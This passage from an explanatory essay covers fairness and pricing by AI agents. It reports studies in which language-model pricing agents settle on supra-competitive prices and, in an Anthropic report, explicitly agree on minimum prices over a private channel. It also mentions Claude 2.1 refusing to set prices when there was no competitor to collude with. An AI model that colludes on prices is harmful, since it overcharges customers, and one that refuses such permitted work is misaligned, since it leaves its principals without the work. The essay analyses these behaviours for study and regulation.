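Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared newer models with 150 people, this time with both in the role of recipient. In a typical case, the model is one of four pirates sharing a treasure worth $236 to it, and it gets items worth $73. That is more than a proportional share, which would be $59, though another pirate may have a better one. The model has to say whether its share is acceptable or, in other versions, whether it would like to swap with another pirate.

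The models in the main comparison gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. The small model Phi-4 agreed most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and 100% agreement isn't possible because people also disagree with one another. The models generally applied stricter standards than people. Unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense. Two models that the researchers trained on the human answers mostly learned to give the most common answer.

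A mediator with stricter standards than its users might reject a division they would all accept. But it shouldn't aim to match the average participant in an experiment either, because Ana and Ben may both care more about keeping the lamp in use than about equal shares. They can tell the agent this, which is better evidence of what they want than any survey.

### Complaints and auctions

A test could also let the members of a group object. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses a procedure that resembles the EconEvals scheduling task. An algorithm proposes a complete division of the items and, if the division is unfair, receives one violation of fairness as feedback. The paper is theoretical and does not test language models, but a tester could put a model in the algorithm's place.

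The tester would still have to decide which complaints count. Suppose Ana and Ben complain whenever they would rather have the other's share. All three divisions in the table then draw a complaint. With the largest total, Ben would swap his lamp for the desk and the rug, which he values at 60. With equal shares, Ana would swap her rug for the desk. In the last row, she would swap her desk for the lamp and the rug, which are worth 55 to her. Every division that uses all three items leaves at least one of them envious. The complaints stop if Ana keeps the desk, Ben keeps the lamp, and they throw out the rug, but both would do at least as well if Ben kept the rug too.

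*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions as another way to allocate resources fairly. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, it suggests giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid with. If the auction works well, no user should prefer another's purchases, because they could have bought the same things with the same budget. This method doesn't require anyone to judge whether one user's satisfaction matters more than another's.

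This works best for things that people can split finely, such as computing time. There is no envy-free way to share the desk, the lamp and the rug, so an auction can't find one. Equal budgets also don't make the agents equally good at bidding. A weaker agent would probably pay more, as in Project Deal, so its user would get less for the same budget.

### Sellers' agents and high prices

Ana and Ben can at least object to a bad division. Customers have no say in how two competing shops instruct their agents, but they pay the prices that result.

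Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It could not send messages, and nobody told it that its rival was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival.

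Each product cost 1 to make. In a single round, self-interested competition would lead to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Agents based on GPT-4 settled on prices well above the competitive level. Even when one version of the instructions reminded them that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the price averaged 1.69. Another version, which only repeated that profit came first, led to even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level.

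These GPT-4 experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, but a newer model gave a similar result. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the second version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, which is 22% above the competitive price.

The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid starting a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered the price by 0.038. These effects are modest, so avoiding price wars explains only part of the result. The agents also tended to follow their rival's price up and down, which makes cutting prices less attractive, much as the threat of punishment does in STEER's repeated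 game.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes similar games with three to eight agents. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit and paid a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

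Anthropic does not give the prices the agents settled on, which makes the second result harder to judge. Sellers with identical costs also charge identical prices when competition is strong, because each has to match the cheapest. If all the agents charged 10.01, customers would not be overcharged. The explicit agreements on minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes the same behaviour in auctions with three buyers, three sellers and a message channel, where every model tested formed cartels.

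More competitors can make high prices harder to sustain. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% above with four and 3% above with five. Prices also stayed near the competitive level when language models faced an older kind of pricing algorithm that did not respond to their attempts to cooperate. Customers may therefore be most at risk in markets with a few sellers that all use similar models.

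### High marks for loyalty

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle, which costs each shop 60. Each of 100 customers would pay up to 100 for one, and they split equally between the shops when the prices are the same.

| Price at both shops | Gain of each shop | Total gain of the customers |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 50 | 3,900 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 95 | 1,750 | 500 |

A benchmark that scored each agent on its shop's profit would give the best marks to the pair that charged 95, because each shop earns 35 times as much as it would at 61. These agents could also pass every test of loyalty, since they need not reveal a secret, break a limit or refuse an instruction.

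Li and Shi criticise other benchmarks for leaving out the principal, whom an agent may have to defend against the person it is talking to. Their own test includes the principal, but it still would not detect the loss to the bicycle customers, who never join the conversation. A tester has to measure that loss separately.

Average welfare would not show it either, because the shops and customers together gain 4,000 at every price in the table. In a simulation, the tester knows the costs and demand, so they can easily calculate the competitive price and report how much more the customers paid.

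### Who should set the limit?

The shop owner could tell the agent to compete, but has little reason to if the high price is profitable. Even an owner with good intentions might not notice the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Owners also can't predict how their wording will affect the agent. The researchers told some agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should have made a price war less of a deterrent, but the average price stayed at 1.69.

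*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that the same model can charge competitive prices in one deployment and higher prices in another. Its memory, the information it receives and how often it updates its prices can all affect what it charges. Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably prevent the higher prices. An inspector who read only the model's instructions could therefore approve a system that overcharges customers.

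Developers can act more broadly, since one change to a model affects every shop that uses it. They could train agents to refuse to agree on minimum prices, a fairly easy rule to state, but this would not stop agents that raise prices together without communicating. A broader rule might block legitimate work. In an early trial by Fish and colleagues, Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs because it refused to set prices, even though the seller had no competitor to collude with. Developers also earn their money from sellers, who could leave a strict developer for a more permissive one.

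This leaves the law, which can bind every seller and protect customers whom no agent in the market represents. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But cartel law usually requires an agreement, and two agents that only watch each other's prices may never make one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that the high price harms consumers, whatever reasoning produced it. In a real market, though, a regulator who judged the price alone could mistake the effects of high costs or strong demand for collusion.

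Regulators could avoid part of this problem by testing pricing agents in simulated markets, where they know the competitive price. Neves and Bussmann (2026), who work at Brazil's competition authority, present such simulations as a tool for agencies like theirs. The outcome of their experiments differed between English and Portuguese, so a regulator should test an agent in the language it will use. It would probably work best for the law to set the limit, for developers to block explicit price-fixing, and for sellers to remain responsible for the prices their agents charge.

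*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing collusion through public rules for the market. It also mentions a harm that these rules could miss, in which platforms and sellers each learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents without agreeing on anything. One such bias, seen in Magentic Marketplace, is the habit of taking the first offer. Sellers who exploit it might be competing to reply first, so an investigator would find no cartel to break up, and the remedy would be a better shopping agent.
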